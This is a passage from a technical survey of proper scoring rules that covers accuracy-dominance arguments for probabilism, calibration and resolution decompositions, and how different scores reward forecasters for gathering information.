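No coherent pair dominates 0.5 and 0.6. A coherent person whose credence in rain is at least one half scores −1 or worse if the day is dry, and one whose credence is lower scores worse than −1 if it rains. The ruler touches the curve's corner after rising by only 0.01. Its ends are then at −0.10 for rain and −0.90 for dry, and no coherent pair gets those scores.

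Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, works out how much continuity the theorem needs. Each coherent pair can be plotted as a point, with its score for rain on one axis and its score for dry on the other. Under the Brier score the points form an unbroken arc. Under the score with the bet they form two arcs, with a gap between (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the incoherent pair above falls just inside a line drawn across the gap. Pruss proves that, for finite scores, dominance is guaranteed if and only if the outer edge has no such gap. The outer edge is the part of the boundary that faces towards higher scores in every world, once the straight lines between all the points are filled in. It has no gap if every point on it has scores of coherent credences arbitrarily close by.

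Some discontinuous scores pass this test. One example is the Brier score with an extra point subtracted whenever a coherent person gave zero credence to the outcome that happens. This score jumps at certainty, but coherent people who are almost certain can still get scores arbitrarily close to what a certain person would get without the penalty, so there is no gap. Pruss notes that someone might even make the penalty infinite, since a person who gives zero credence to the truth can never recover by conditionalising on evidence to which she gave nonzero credence.

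The theorem holds without additivity if the score is continuous. Pettigrew announced this result, which extends the dominance argument to scores that are continuous and strictly proper but not additive, such as one he calls logsumexp. Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, judged Pettigrew's proof deficient and gave his own, and Nielsen found another. Nielsen also weakened the strict propriety requirement to allow ties among coherent sets of credences, as long as a coherent person always expects incoherent credences to do worse than her own.

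Pruss gives reasons to doubt that the value of a credence always changes continuously, even though a slight change in credence should make only a slight difference to accuracy. A person may need a credence above some threshold to count as knowing a claim, and knowledge may have a special value. For claims central to someone's view of the world, such as whether God exists, it may matter a lot whether her credence is above or below one half. The bet in the example makes the value of a credence about rain jump in this way, which is enough to make the dominance argument fail.

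### Can an improper score measure accuracy?

Several philosophers, including Paul Horwich and Alvin Goldman, have proposed the absolute score as a measure of accuracy. It is continuous, additive and strictly truth-directed, so weak propriety is the only one of Campbell-Moore and Levinstein's premises that excludes it. Their argument against the absolute score therefore depends on the case for weak propriety.

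Joyce's later work argues from objective chance. Any coherent set of credences could match the chances, and someone who learned only that a particular set did would be rationally required to adopt it. If other credences were at least as accurate in every world and more accurate in some, she would be permitted to adopt them instead, contradicting the requirement. So no coherent credences can be dominated, even in this weaker sense. The absolute score violates this conclusion in the example with three claims.

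The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections to this argument. First, Alan Hájek doubts that every coherent set of credences could match the chances, because some sets include credences about the chances, and claims about chances may not themselves have chances. The encyclopedia suggests that claims about ethics or mathematics may not have them either. Second, the argument may prove too much. If a mischievous god told someone that a particular incoherent set of credences was the only rational response to her evidence, similar reasoning would protect that set from being dominated. Restricting the argument to coherent credences would avoid this, but the argument is supposed to establish probabilism, the view that credences should be coherent.

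Williams and Pettigrew use a calibration test instead. Suppose someone must have the same credence x in three claims, of which two are true. They hold that her most accurate credence is two thirds, the share of the claims that are true. The Brier score, −2(1 − x)² − x², is highest at that credence. The absolute score, −2(1 − x) − x, simplifies to x − 2 and is highest at a credence of 1. Williams and Pettigrew prove that an additive, continuous score passes this test for every set of claims if and only if it is strictly proper. A defender of the absolute score can reject the test, but she then has to explain why certainty in all three claims is more accurate than a credence of two thirds in each, even though one claim is false.

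### Closeness to the truth

Oddie argues in *What Accuracy Could Not Be* that proper scores mismeasure accuracy because they ignore how close a false possibility is to the true one. Suppose the weather can be hot or cool, and rainy or dry, and it is in fact hot and rainy. One person is certain that it is hot and dry, which is wrong on one count. Another spreads her credence evenly over the three false combinations, including cool and dry, which is wrong on both. Oddie's Proximity principle implies that the first person is at least as accurate as the second, because the first puts all her credence on one of the false combinations closest to the truth.

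The Brier score, however, ranks the second person higher. The four combinations give fifteen possible answers to the question of what the weather is, including incomplete ones such as "hot" or "not both hot and rainy". The first person's average score over all fifteen is −0.53, and the second's is about −0.36.

Giving some answers more weight than others doesn't solve the problem. Oddie assumes an additive, truth-directed and bounded score that treats a claim and its negation symmetrically. If such a score is even weakly proper, the penalty for a credence of one half is less than half the penalty for being completely wrong (a quarter of it under the Brier score). Hedging therefore incurs only a small penalty, and Oddie shows that if the weights are the same in every world, Proximity can hold only if almost all the answers have zero weight. The exceptions that matter are "it is hot if and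 only if it is rainy" and its negation. A person certain of "hot and dry" is completely wrong about both. Someone who divides her credence equally between "hot and dry" and "cool and dry" has a credence of one half in each, so she gets the better score and Proximity still fails.

Joyce had anticipated this kind of complaint. Kepler believed the earth's orbit is an ellipse, and Copernicus believed it is a circle. Both were strictly wrong, but Kepler seems closer to the truth. Joyce replied that Kepler's belief would have led him to many more true beliefs, such as that the earth's distance from the sun varies with the seasons, so an ordinary score would favour him overall. Oddie tests this reply on the weather example. If every answer counts equally, someone who is certain of any false combination is completely wrong about eight of the fifteen answers and right about the other seven, so being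 certain of cool and dry is no worse than being certain of hot and dry. Greaves and Wallace suggested giving more weight to answers that group similar possibilities together. Suitable weights rank those two certainties correctly, but they don't help when one person is certain and another hedges.

The weights could instead depend on which world is actual, so that a mistake matters more in some worlds than in others. Oddie proves that this conflicts with a slightly stronger version of Proximity. Such weights can also make the score improper. Suppose errors about rain count double when it rains. Someone with credence q in rain then expects a credence of p to score −2q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p², which is highest at p = 2q/(1 + q). If their own credence is 0.5, they expect a credence of two thirds to be more accurate. A defender of propriety can insist on fixed weights, but then how much it matters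 to be right about a claim can't depend on the facts.

Unbounded scores don't help either, since they usually give every false certainty the same infinite penalty, whether it is a near miss or a distant one. Oddie leaves open whether a non-additive score could satisfy both principles, but he doubts it. The underlying dispute is about whether accuracy depends only on how close each credence is to a truth value, as in Truth-directedness, or also on how close the possibilities are to each other, as in Proximity. Someone who cares only about truth values can reject Proximity, but must then accept that spreading credence over distant errors can be more accurate than being certain of a near miss.

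### Propriety for incoherent people

Propriety requires that people with coherent credences expect no other credences to score better than their own, but it places no such requirement on people with incoherent credences. Pruss develops John Norton's complaint that this is unfair to anyone who thinks incoherent credences can be rational.

Pruss gives a rule for calculating an expected score from incoherent credences, which answers the obvious reply that an incoherent person has no well-defined expected score. The rule starts with the worst possible payoff and, for each step up to the next payoff, adds the size of the step times the person's credence that she will get at least that payoff. This equals the ordinary expected value when her credences are coherent. Even when they are incoherent, the rule never favours an option that is worse in every world, provided she gives credence 0 to impossible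 claims, 1 to necessary claims, and at least as much to a claim as to any other claim that implies it.

The person with credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in dry meets these conditions. Under the Brier score she values her own credences at −0.74 + 0.4 × 0.7 = −0.46, and the coherent pair 0.6 and 0.4 at −0.44. If it is absurd for a coherent person to want to change her credences without evidence, she can argue that it is equally absurd for her, so the Brier score must be the wrong measure. She can object in the same way to any score that supports the dominance theorem, since by that theorem there are always coherent credences she would have to prefer to her own.

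The argument also requires every coherent set of credences to be rationally permissible. Some philosophers deny this, for example because they think nobody should give zero credence to a real possibility. If even one coherent set is irrational, it may not matter whether a person with those credences would want to change them. Pruss excludes one such set and builds a score that is continuous on the coherent credences and strictly proper for every permissible set. He gives all incoherent credences the same score as the excluded set, so nothing dominates them. He concludes that accuracy arguments provide some evidence for probabilism, but not very much.

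## What a good score says about predictive accuracy

The accuracy debate is about how to score each credence given the truth. An editor who has scored a forecaster for a year instead knows her score and wants to infer how close her forecasts were to the true probabilities. From here on, q is the true probability of the outcome, which the forecaster may not know. The formula for the expected score stays the same.

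### When a nearly best score means a nearly correct forecast

A score can have its only maximum at the correct forecast and still come close to that maximum a long way off. Suppose a temperature forecast that misses by d degrees scores

−d²/(1 + d⁴).

Only a perfect forecast scores 0. But replacing the error d with 1/d leaves the score unchanged, so a forecast that is off by 100 degrees gets the same score, about −0.0001, as one that is off by a hundredth of a degree. The lowest possible score is −0.5, for a forecast that is off by one degree.

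That score is smooth, and the problem arises because forecasts can be arbitrarily large. Probabilities are limited to between 0 and 1, but a jump in the score can cause the same problem. Suppose that when it rains, a report of 1 scores 0, a report of 0 scores −1, and any report p in between scores −p. A report of 0.001 then scores −0.001, which is almost perfect, although the forecaster gave rain almost no chance.

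Continuity rules out both cases if the set of possible reports is bounded and includes its boundary, as the range from 0 to 1 does.

1. Choose a tolerance ε and remove all reports less than ε from the correct one. The remaining reports still form a closed and bounded set.
2. A continuous score has a highest value on such a set, and some report reaches it.
3. That report isn't the correct one, so its score is below the maximum by some positive amount δ.
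4. Any report that scores within less than δ of the maximum is therefore within ε of the correct one.

For a yes-or-no event and a strictly proper score, we don't need the score to be continuous. The expected score has a single peak at q, so any report more than ε away has a lower expected score than q − ε or q + ε, whichever is on its side. We can therefore take δ to be the smaller of the two losses in expected score from reporting q − ε or q + ε instead of q.

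Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, prove a version for forecasts made up of several numbers, which can be unbounded. They assume that the score is strictly consistent, that the expected score is continuous, and that the correct report changes continuously as one probability distribution blends into another. Any report is then connected to the correct one by a path along which the expected score never gets worse. If the path starts more than ε from the correct report, it crosses the sphere of radius ε around that report. The sphere is closed and bounded, so steps 2 and 3 apply to it. The temperature score above isn't strictly consistent for the mean, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

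### From the shortfall to a distance

The shortfall is the expected score that a forecaster loses by reporting p when the probability is q:

d(p, q) = S(q, q) − S(p, q).

Waghmare and Ziegel call this the divergence of the score. On the graph from the curvature section, it is the gap at q between the curve G and its tangent at p.

The expected Brier score can be rewritten as −q(1 − q) − (p − q)². The first term is what a perfect forecaster would expect, so the shortfall is the squared distance (p − q)². For the logarithmic score, subtracting the two expected scores gives

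q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one distribution is from another. It isn't symmetric. Reporting 0.01 when the truth is 0.1 loses 0.144, while reporting 0.1 when the truth is 0.01 loses only 0.071. Under the Brier score both mistakes lose 0.0081.

As the report t moves, the expected score changes at the rate G″(t)(q − t). Adding up these changes from the actual report p to the true probability q gives the whole shortfall. If the curvature G″ is at least m > 0 everywhere (strong convexity), the shortfall is at least (m/2)(p − q)². The report is therefore within √(2 × shortfall/m) of the truth.

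| Score | Lowest curvature m | Greatest possible distance | If the shortfall is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | √shortfall | 0.1 |
| Logarithmic | 4 | √(shortfall/2) | 0.071 |

The logarithmic score's curvature, 1/(t(1 − t)), is lowest at one half, where the bound is nearly exact. Near 0 and 1, a given shortfall limits the error more tightly. If the true probability is 0.01, a logarithmic shortfall of 0.01 means the report is at most about 0.031, while the same Brier shortfall allows a report of 0.11. The formula gives no bound for the fourth-power score, because its curvature falls to zero at one half. If the true probability is 0.5, a report of 0.74 has a shortfall of only 0.01.

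The logarithmic bound is the two-outcome case of Pinsker's inequality, and the general case follows from it. For any event A, such as more than 10 mm of rain, the logarithmic score of a full rainfall forecast equals its score on whether A happens plus its score on the exact amount given whether A happened. The shortfall splits in the same way, and neither part can be negative. So the shortfall on A is no larger than the total shortfall, and the forecast's probability for A must be within √(total shortfall/2) of the true one. This holds for every event at once, however many outcomes there are.

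When there are many outcomes, a forecast can have a nearly perfect expected Brier score and still be badly wrong about the chance that one of a group of outcomes occurs. Suppose a raffle has 100 equally likely tickets, and a forecaster gives a probability of 0.02 to each of the first fifty and 0 to the rest. On Brier's original scale, which sums the squared errors over all outcomes, her expected score is only 100 × 0.01² = 0.01 worse than the best possible. Each probability is off by 0.01, but she is certain that one of the first fifty tickets will win, when the chance is one half. Her expected logarithmic score is infinitely worse than the best possible, because she gives zero probability to tickets that could win.

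Even the logarithmic bound limits only the differences between forecast and true probabilities, not their ratios, which matter for rare disasters. Suppose the true distribution is a standard bell curve, so the chance of a value above 6 is about one in a billion. A forecaster mixes 99.9% of that curve with 0.1% of a distribution that puts a tenth of its probability above 6. Her shortfall is at most about 0.001, but she thinks a value above 6 is 100,000 times likelier than it is. Waghmare and Ziegel report a general theorem by Brehmer and Strokorb that, under weak conditions on the score, however small a shortfall you choose, some forecast with the wrong tail has a smaller one.

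### Two strictly proper scores, two rankings

Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.1. One forecaster reports 0.01 and another reports 0.2. Their shortfalls are:

| Report | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0081 | 0.144 |
| 0.2 | 0.0100 | 0.037 |

The first forecaster wins under the Brier score and the second under the logarithmic score. The result in Schervish's example of two rainy days, above, could have been luck, but these are expected scores, so more data won't make the rankings agree. Waghmare and Ziegel say this is unavoidable. Strict propriety ensures that the true probability ranks first, but it doesn't directly determine how to rank two forecasts that both miss it.

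The split comes from the weights on decision thresholds. The report of 0.01 leads to mistakes at thresholds between 0.01 and 0.1, while the report of 0.2 leads to mistakes at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.2. The logarithmic score weights the lower range more heavily.

An improper score can rank the wrong forecaster first. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* tests this with artificial forecasters whose correct order is partly known in advance: three with different amounts of information, one pessimist and one optimist. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, turns a forecast of a quantity into a yes-or-no forecast at every threshold and adds up the Brier scores. The best-informed forecaster averages −0.495 on the CRPS, the pessimist −0.576 and the least-informed −1.374. The CRPS and the logarithmic score both match the known order, but the linear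 score ranks the pessimist first. The differences were statistically significant.

### Is the nearer forecast always better?

If two reports are on the same side of the truth, the nearer one has the better expected score under every strictly proper score. When the truth is 0.1, for example, a report of 0.15 has a better expected score than a report of 0.2. This property, called order sensitivity, follows from the single peak in the expected score. It doesn't determine whether 0.01 or 0.2 has the better expected score, because the truth is between them.

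When a forecast consists of several numbers, it is less clear what "nearer" to the truth means. Fissler and Ziegel study three versions. The weakest applies only to reports on the same straight line ending at the truth. For full probability forecasts, every strictly proper score satisfies this version, because G is strictly convex along the line and the argument for a single peak applies there.

A stronger requirement is that improving one number, without making any other worse, should always improve the score. This can fail even for a strictly consistent score. Suppose a forecaster gives the mean temperature for two cities, with errors a and b, and her shortfall is

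a² + 1.6ab + b².

This is positive unless both errors are zero, and it comes from a legitimate score for a pair of means. If her forecasts are one degree too high in one city and one degree too low in the other, she loses 0.4, because the errors partly cancel out in the score. If she then corrects the second forecast completely, her loss rises to 1.

When a forecast consists of several numbers, moving one closer to its correct value can worsen the expected score, even if the others stay the same. Fissler and Ziegel show that, in most cases of practical interest, a score avoids this only if it is a sum of separate scores, one for each number, and each number is elicitable by itself. That excludes the mean paired with the variance, and value-at-risk paired with expected shortfall, although a forecaster can be scored on either pair as a whole.

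The strictest requirement is that the closer of two reports always gets the better expected score, wherever the two reports lie. For a mean, Savage showed in 1971 that squared error is essentially the only score that meets it. A probability of rain is a mean, so an editor who wants to meet this requirement has to use the Brier score. For several means, Fissler and Ziegel find that he must measure closeness by straight-line distance and add the squared errors with equal weights. If he measures closeness by the sum of the absolute errors instead, no score in the class they study meets the requirement. They also prove that no sufficiently regular score meets it for quantiles, as long as the set of possible distributions is rich enough.

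### Forecasts that win under every score

Sometimes the choice of score doesn't matter. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) extends Schervish's thresholds from yes-or-no events to forecasts of quantities. In its example, an investor can pay a fixed cost θ for an unknown future revenue y, and does so if a forecast x of the mean revenue is above θ. If θ falls between x and y, the investor makes the wrong choice and loses |y − θ| compared with someone who knew y. Under some technical conditions, every score that is consistent for the mean is a weighted total of these losses over all values of θ.

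If one forecast has an average loss at least as low as another's at every θ, it does at least as well under every consistent score. Ehm and colleagues say that such a forecast dominates the other. They plot average loss against θ in what they call a Murphy diagram, where a dominant forecast's curve never rises above the other's. With a finite set of data, checking a finite number of values of θ is enough.

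They illustrate dominance with four forecasters. Nature draws a number μ from a standard bell curve, and then draws the outcome from a bell curve with variance 1 centred on μ. One forecaster knows μ and reports it. A steady forecaster always reports the long-run mean, 0. An erratic one knows μ but ends up 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. The last reports −μ. Working out their expected losses, beyond those of the forecaster who reports μ, gives:

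| Forecaster | Squared error | Eve's loss at θ = 0 | Eve's loss at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports μ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady | 1 | 0.399 | 0.008 |
| Erratic | 1 | 0.157 | 0.045 |
| Reports −μ | 4 | 0.798 | 0.108 |

The steady and erratic forecasters tie on squared error, but neither dominates the other. Eve should prefer the erratic one if the investment costs 0 and the steady one if it costs 2, so other consistent scores can put either of them ahead. The steady forecaster does dominate the one who reports −μ, because the steady forecaster's report of 0 always lies between μ and −μ, which makes it nearer to μ and on the same side of it as −μ.

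A forecaster also dominates another if she knows everything the other knows, and more, and both use their information perfectly. Ehm and colleagues cite a proof of this by Holzmann and Eulert. Real forecasters rarely use their information perfectly, and each often knows something the other doesn't, so the theorem seldom applies in practice.

### Choosing a score when rankings differ

*Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) calls the literature on choosing among proper scores very sparse compared with the large body of work on determining which scores are proper. Most people use the Brier, logarithmic or spherical score.

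In their review, also from 2025, Waghmare and Ziegel recommend fitting the score to the application. Someone who mainly cares about floods can use a version of the CRPS that gives more weight to high thresholds, so that errors about heavy rain count for more. Doubling the scale of a quantity doubles its CRPS, so a plain CRPS average over calm and windy sites mostly reflects the windy ones. Bolin and Wallin proposed a rescaled version to correct this.

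Fissler and Ziegel advise anyone who knows how much loss forecast errors will cause to use that loss as the score. Everyone else should choose a score before looking at the data, since otherwise they could pick one that ranks their favourite forecast first.

### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

An average score mixes together several things that the editor may want to know separately. Suppose a forecaster reports 0.2 on 50 days, of which 5 turn out wet, and 0.8 on another 50 days, of which 35 turn out wet. Her average Brier score is −0.16. To see where it comes from, group the days by what she reported. If she reported r on a group of days and it rained on a fraction f of them, her average score for the group is

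−f(1 − f) − (r − f)².

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 20% of the days when she says 20%, and likewise for every other number she uses. The average of the second term over all the days is her miscalibration. In this example, it rained on 10% of the days when she said 20% and on 70% of the days when she said 80%, so each report was off by 0.1 and her miscalibration is 0.1² = 0.01.

The first term splits further. It rained on 40% of days overall, and a forecaster with nothing else to go on could say 0.4 every day and score −0.4 × 0.6 = −0.24. That 0.24 is the uncertainty, which depends on the weather and not on the forecaster. She improves on it by sorting the days into a wetter group and a drier one. Her resolution is the average squared distance of the groups' rain frequencies from 0.4, which is 0.3² = 0.09. So

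average score = resolution − miscalibration − uncertainty = 0.09 − 0.01 − 0.24 = −0.16.

Here she is beside four others who forecast the same 100 days:

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | −0.16 |
| Same groups, says 0.1 or 0.7 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | −0.15 |
| Same groups, says 0 or 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 | −0.20 |
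| Says 0.4 every day | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| Says 1 before every dry day, 0 before every wet one | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | −1 |

The forecaster who says 0.4 every day is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't distinguish one day from another. The forecaster in the last row gets the worst possible score but has the highest possible resolution, because a reader could predict the weather perfectly by reversing his forecasts.

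Waghmare and Ziegel explain that every proper score can be split in the same way, with the score's own shortfall replacing squared distance. Miscalibration is the average shortfall of the reports, and resolution is the average shortfall of the overall rain frequency, both measured with the observed frequencies treated as the truth. Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster who says 0 or 1 has infinite miscalibration, because it rained on 5 days when she had ruled it out. She therefore loses to the forecaster who always says 0.4, although she beats him under the Brier score.

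The split needs many days for each probability a forecaster uses. If she never gives the same probability twice, every group contains a single day and its rain frequency is 0 or 1. Her resolution then takes its highest possible value, and her whole squared error appears as miscalibration, however good her forecasts are.

### How little one score shows

The editor can't observe the shortfall, because it is an average over possible outcomes and she sees only the one that happened. A forecaster who correctly reports a 0.7 chance of rain has no shortfall, but her Brier score is still −0.09 if it rains and −0.49 if it doesn't. Her expected score of −0.21 comes entirely from uncertainty about the weather. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, someone who knows no meteorology can forecast 0.02 every day and average about −0.02.

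Comparing two forecasters on the same days removes the uncertainty term, but a lot of luck remains. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7, and one forecaster reports 0.7 while her rival reports 0.6. She outscores him by 0.07 if it rains and trails him by 0.13 if it doesn't. Her average lead is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 a day, which is his shortfall. The standard deviation of her daily lead is about 0.092, nine times the average, and he has a 30% chance of beating her on any one day.

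If the days are independent, her average lead is twice its standard error after about 336 days, when she has roughly a 98% chance of being ahead. If the rival had reported 0.65, this would take about 1,340 days. Halving his error cuts his shortfall to a quarter but only halves the daily noise, so the editor needs four times as many days to tell them apart.

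## How the shape of the score rewards gathering information

Under every strictly proper score, a forecaster who already has a belief gets her highest expected score by reporting it. But she also decides how much work to do before forming that belief, and some scores reward that work much more than others.

In the earlier barometer example, the forecaster starts with a belief of 0.5, and checking the barometer will move her to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. Suppose the barometer is across town, and she dislikes the trip as much as losing 0.1 points. Under the Brier score, checking raises her expected score from −0.25 to −0.16, a gain of 0.09, so she stays at home and reports 0.5. Under the logarithmic score, it raises her expected score from −0.693 to −0.500, a gain of 0.193, so she makes the trip. She reports honestly under both scores, but the newspaper gets a more useful forecast under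 the logarithmic score.

### The value of a signal

A signal is anything that might change her belief, such as the barometer. The signal's value under a score depends on the convex curve G, which gives her expected score for an honest report.

1. If she doesn't look, she reports her starting belief q₀ and expects G(q₀).
2. If she looks, she moves to some updated belief X, reports it, and then expects G(X).
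3. She doesn't know in advance what she will see, so before looking she expects the average of G(X) over the possible updates. Her gain is E[G(X)] − G(q₀).

The updated beliefs must average to q₀, as 0.8 and 0.2 average to 0.5. On a convex curve, the average height at several points is at least the height at their average, so the gain is never negative. Under a strictly proper score, the gain is positive whenever the signal might change her belief.

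Neyman describes the same quantity in terms of the shortfall, which is the score a forecaster would expect to lose by still reporting q₀ after news has moved her to X. This shortfall is the value of the news to her, and its average over the possible updates is the gain. Under the Brier score, the shortfall is 0.3² = 0.09 whichever way the barometer moves.

For small updates, the gap between G and its tangent at q₀ is about half the curvature times the squared change in belief. The gain is therefore about

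½ G″(q₀) × the variance of X.

The Brier score has a curvature of 2 everywhere, so its gain exactly equals the variance. The logarithmic score has a curvature of 4 at one half, which gives an estimate of 2 × 0.09 = 0.18. The true gain is slightly higher because the curvature increases away from one half.

### Putting scores on a common scale

These gains don't yet show that the logarithmic score has the better shape. The newspaper could triple the Brier score, which would triple its gain to 0.27 and send the forecaster across town. To compare shapes we have to fix the size of the scores first, and the answer depends on how we do it. Here is the gain from the barometer on four scales:

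| What is held fixed | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| The formulas as first given | 0.09 | 0.193 |
| G has a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1 | 0.36 | 0.278 |
| Average pay for knowing the true probability is 1, and a report of ½ earns 0 | 1.08 | 0.998 |
| Every payment is between 0 and 1 | 0.09 | impossible |

*Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) uses the second scale. It limits an honest forecaster's expected payment, but individual payments can fall outside the range. The Brier payment on this scale is 1 − 4(x − p)², so someone who is certain and wrong owes 3. The third scale averages over true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last scale suits a newspaper with a fixed budget and no power to fine anyone. No multiple of the logarithmic score fits it, because the penalty for assigning zero probability to the actual outcome is infinite.

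### Paying for coin flips

Real forecasters can usually gather more information, and they stop when it isn't worth the cost. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, model this with a biased coin. An expert has to forecast whether the coin will land heads tomorrow. She starts by thinking that every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and today she can flip the coin as often as she likes at a cost of c per flip. After seeing k heads in n flips, she believes the coin will land heads tomorrow with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2).

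The model resembles modern weather forecasting. Forecasters run a simulation of the atmosphere between 5 and 100 times from slightly different starting conditions. If 60% of the runs produce rain, they put the chance of rain near 60%. Each run is like a flip in the model, and each uses computing time.

Neyman and colleagues use the third scale in the table above. On that scale, one more flip adds these amounts to the expert's expected score:

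| Flips so far | Belief | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.293 |
| 4 heads, 4 tails | 0.5 | 0.0248 | 0.0214 |
| 8 heads | 0.9 | 0.0089 | 0.0181 |

When the coin looks fair, another flip raises an expert's expected reward slightly more under the Brier score than under the logarithmic score, but when the coin looks lopsided, it raises the reward about twice as much under the logarithmic score. If each flip reduces the reward by 0.01, an expert who considers one flip at a time will stop after eight heads under the Brier score but continue under the logarithmic score.

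We can find out which score leads to better forecasts overall by working out when the forecaster stops gathering information and how far off her forecast is then.

1. After many flips, the next one changes her belief q with a variance of about q(1 − q)/n². By the formula for small updates, it is worth about q(1 − q)G″(q)/(2n²).
2. She stops when this falls below c, which happens after about √(q(1 − q)G″(q)/(2c)) flips.
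3. The share of heads in n flips typically misses the true bias p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). Putting in the number of flips from step 2, with her belief now close to p, gives (2c × p(1 − p)/G″(p))^(1/4). The average size of the miss is about 0.8 times this.
4. Averaging over all biases gives an expected error of about 0.8 × (2c)^(1/4) × Ind, where

Ind = ∫₀¹ (x(1 − x)/G″(x))^(1/4) dx.

Neyman and colleagues call Ind the incentivization index. They prove that a score with a lower index produces a smaller expected error than one with a higher index, once the cost per flip is low enough. The theorem also covers an expert who plans several flips ahead, because planning ahead makes almost no difference to when she stops. It requires the curvature to stay above some positive number and not to change too abruptly, which rules out the fourth-power score with its flat spot at one half. The theorem gives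 no threshold for the cost per flip, but in simulations they found that the index was still informative at larger costs.

The index is 0.260 for the logarithmic score, 0.279 for the Brier score and 0.296 for the spherical score. The lowest possible value is 0.253, and only one continuously differentiable score on this scale reaches it. For x above one half, its curvature is proportional to

x^(1/5)/(1 − x)^(7/5),

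and below one half it is the mirror image. The curvature grows towards certainty even faster than the logarithmic score's does, and this score too gives minus infinity to someone who ruled out what happened. Curvature near certainty is cheap for the organiser, because it only raises the pay of experts whose coins are more lopsided still, and there are few of those.

When each flip costs 0.0001, these indices give an average error of about 0.0265 under the Brier score, 0.0247 under the logarithmic score and 0.0240 under the best score. These differences are modest, but closing them by raising payments would be expensive. The error is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the payments, so halving it takes payments sixteen times as large. A newspaper using the Brier score would have to pay about a third more to match the logarithmic score, and nearly half more to match the best one.

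The logarithmic score makes it worthwhile to flip a coin about the same number of times whatever its bias, because the score's curvature cancels the factor q(1 − q) in step 2. If each flip reduces the forecaster's payoff by 0.0001, that number is about 160. Under the Brier score, it is about 170 for a fair coin but only about 100 for one that lands heads 90% of the time.

The Brier score's pattern helps if large errors matter much more than small ones, because the largest errors tend to come from nearly fair coins. Neyman and colleagues also rank scores by the average of the error raised to a power. The logarithmic score beats the Brier score at the first, second and fourth powers, but the Brier score is slightly ahead at the eighth and clearly ahead at the sixteenth. So even in this simple model, the best score depends on how much weight the organiser gives to large errors.

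### The strongest incentive is a bet

In the barometer example, the forecaster either makes the trip or doesn't. The newspaper knows that her starting belief is 0.5, and every payment has to be between 0 and 1. Chen and Yu credit Hartline and colleagues with showing that the best G in this kind of problem is V-shaped, with its point at the starting belief.

A drawing is enough to prove it. Take any convex curve G whose payments fit the range, and join its points at 0, 0.5 and 1 with two straight lines. A convex curve never rises above a line joining two of its points, so the lines are at least as high as the curve at 0.2 and 0.8. The height at 0.5 hasn't changed, so the gain can't have fallen. The payments also still fit the range. For each outcome, pay differs most between a report of 0 and a report of 1, and that difference depends on how steep G is at its ends, where the straight lines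 are no steeper than the curve.

If her starting belief is one half, the zero-one score has the steepest V that fits the range. It gives her 1 if the outcome she called more likely happens and 0 otherwise. Her expected score is 0.5 without the barometer and 0.8 with it. This gain of 0.3 is more than three times the 0.09 she gains under the Brier score.

For other starting beliefs, the newspaper changes the payments. If she starts at 0.2, it lets her choose between a payment of 1 if it rains and a payment of 0.25 if it stays dry. Both have an expected value of 0.2, so she can raise her expected payment only by finding out whether rain is more or less likely than she first believed.

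The bet's relative advantage over the Brier score is greatest for weak signals. If a signal moves her probability from 0.5 by a distance d in either direction, her expected score rises by d under the bet and by d² under the Brier score. When d is 0.01, the gain under the bet is 100 times as large.

The drawback is that the newspaper gets a vaguer forecast. The bet is proper but not strictly proper, so someone who has seen the barometer fall and believes the probability is 0.8 can report 0.51 or 1 without lowering their expected score.

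The newspaper can make honesty strictly best again by mixing in a little of the Brier score. If it pays 99% of the zero-one score plus 1% of 1 − (x − p)², the gain from the barometer falls only from 0.3 to 0.2979. Any positive share of the Brier score would work. There is no best strictly proper score here, because such scores can bring the gain as close to 0.3 as we like but never reach it. A gain of 0.3 requires G to be straight on both sides of 0.5.

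With a Brier share of only 1%, a small payment from the umbrella shop can noticeably change the number she reports. If the shop offers her 0.001 for each unit of probability, her report moves by 0.05, compared with 0.0005 under the Brier score alone. If it offers 0.01, she will report 1 when she believes 0.8. With a Brier share of 10%, the lower offer moves her report by only 0.005, and the gain from the barometer is still 0.279. The newspaper therefore has to decide how much of her effort to give up for a more trustworthy report.

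To set the bet well, the newspaper also has to know her starting probability. If she starts at 0.9 and a signal might move her to 0.85 or 0.95, a bet centred on one half pays her nothing for getting the signal. Small mistakes do limited damage, because putting the point of the V within a distance ε of the right place lowers the gain by at most 3ε.

A bet also gives her little reason to keep gathering information. Suppose the barometer has moved her to 0.8, and a radar image would then move her to 0.95 or 0.65 with equal probability. She would predict rain in either case, so the image adds nothing to her expected zero-one score, but it improves her expected Brier score by 0.15² = 0.0225. Similarly, after the coin lands heads once, one more flip adds nothing to her expected zero-one score, since it can at most bring her back to one half.

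### Several questions at once

Organisers often ask about many things together and average the scores, which can waste most of the incentive to gather information. Suppose a teacher asks a student to judge whether a classmate's essay contains each of ten common mistakes. Before reading the essay, the student gives each mistake a probability of one half. Reading it will settle one of the ten, but the student can't tell in advance which, and the other nine will stay at one half.

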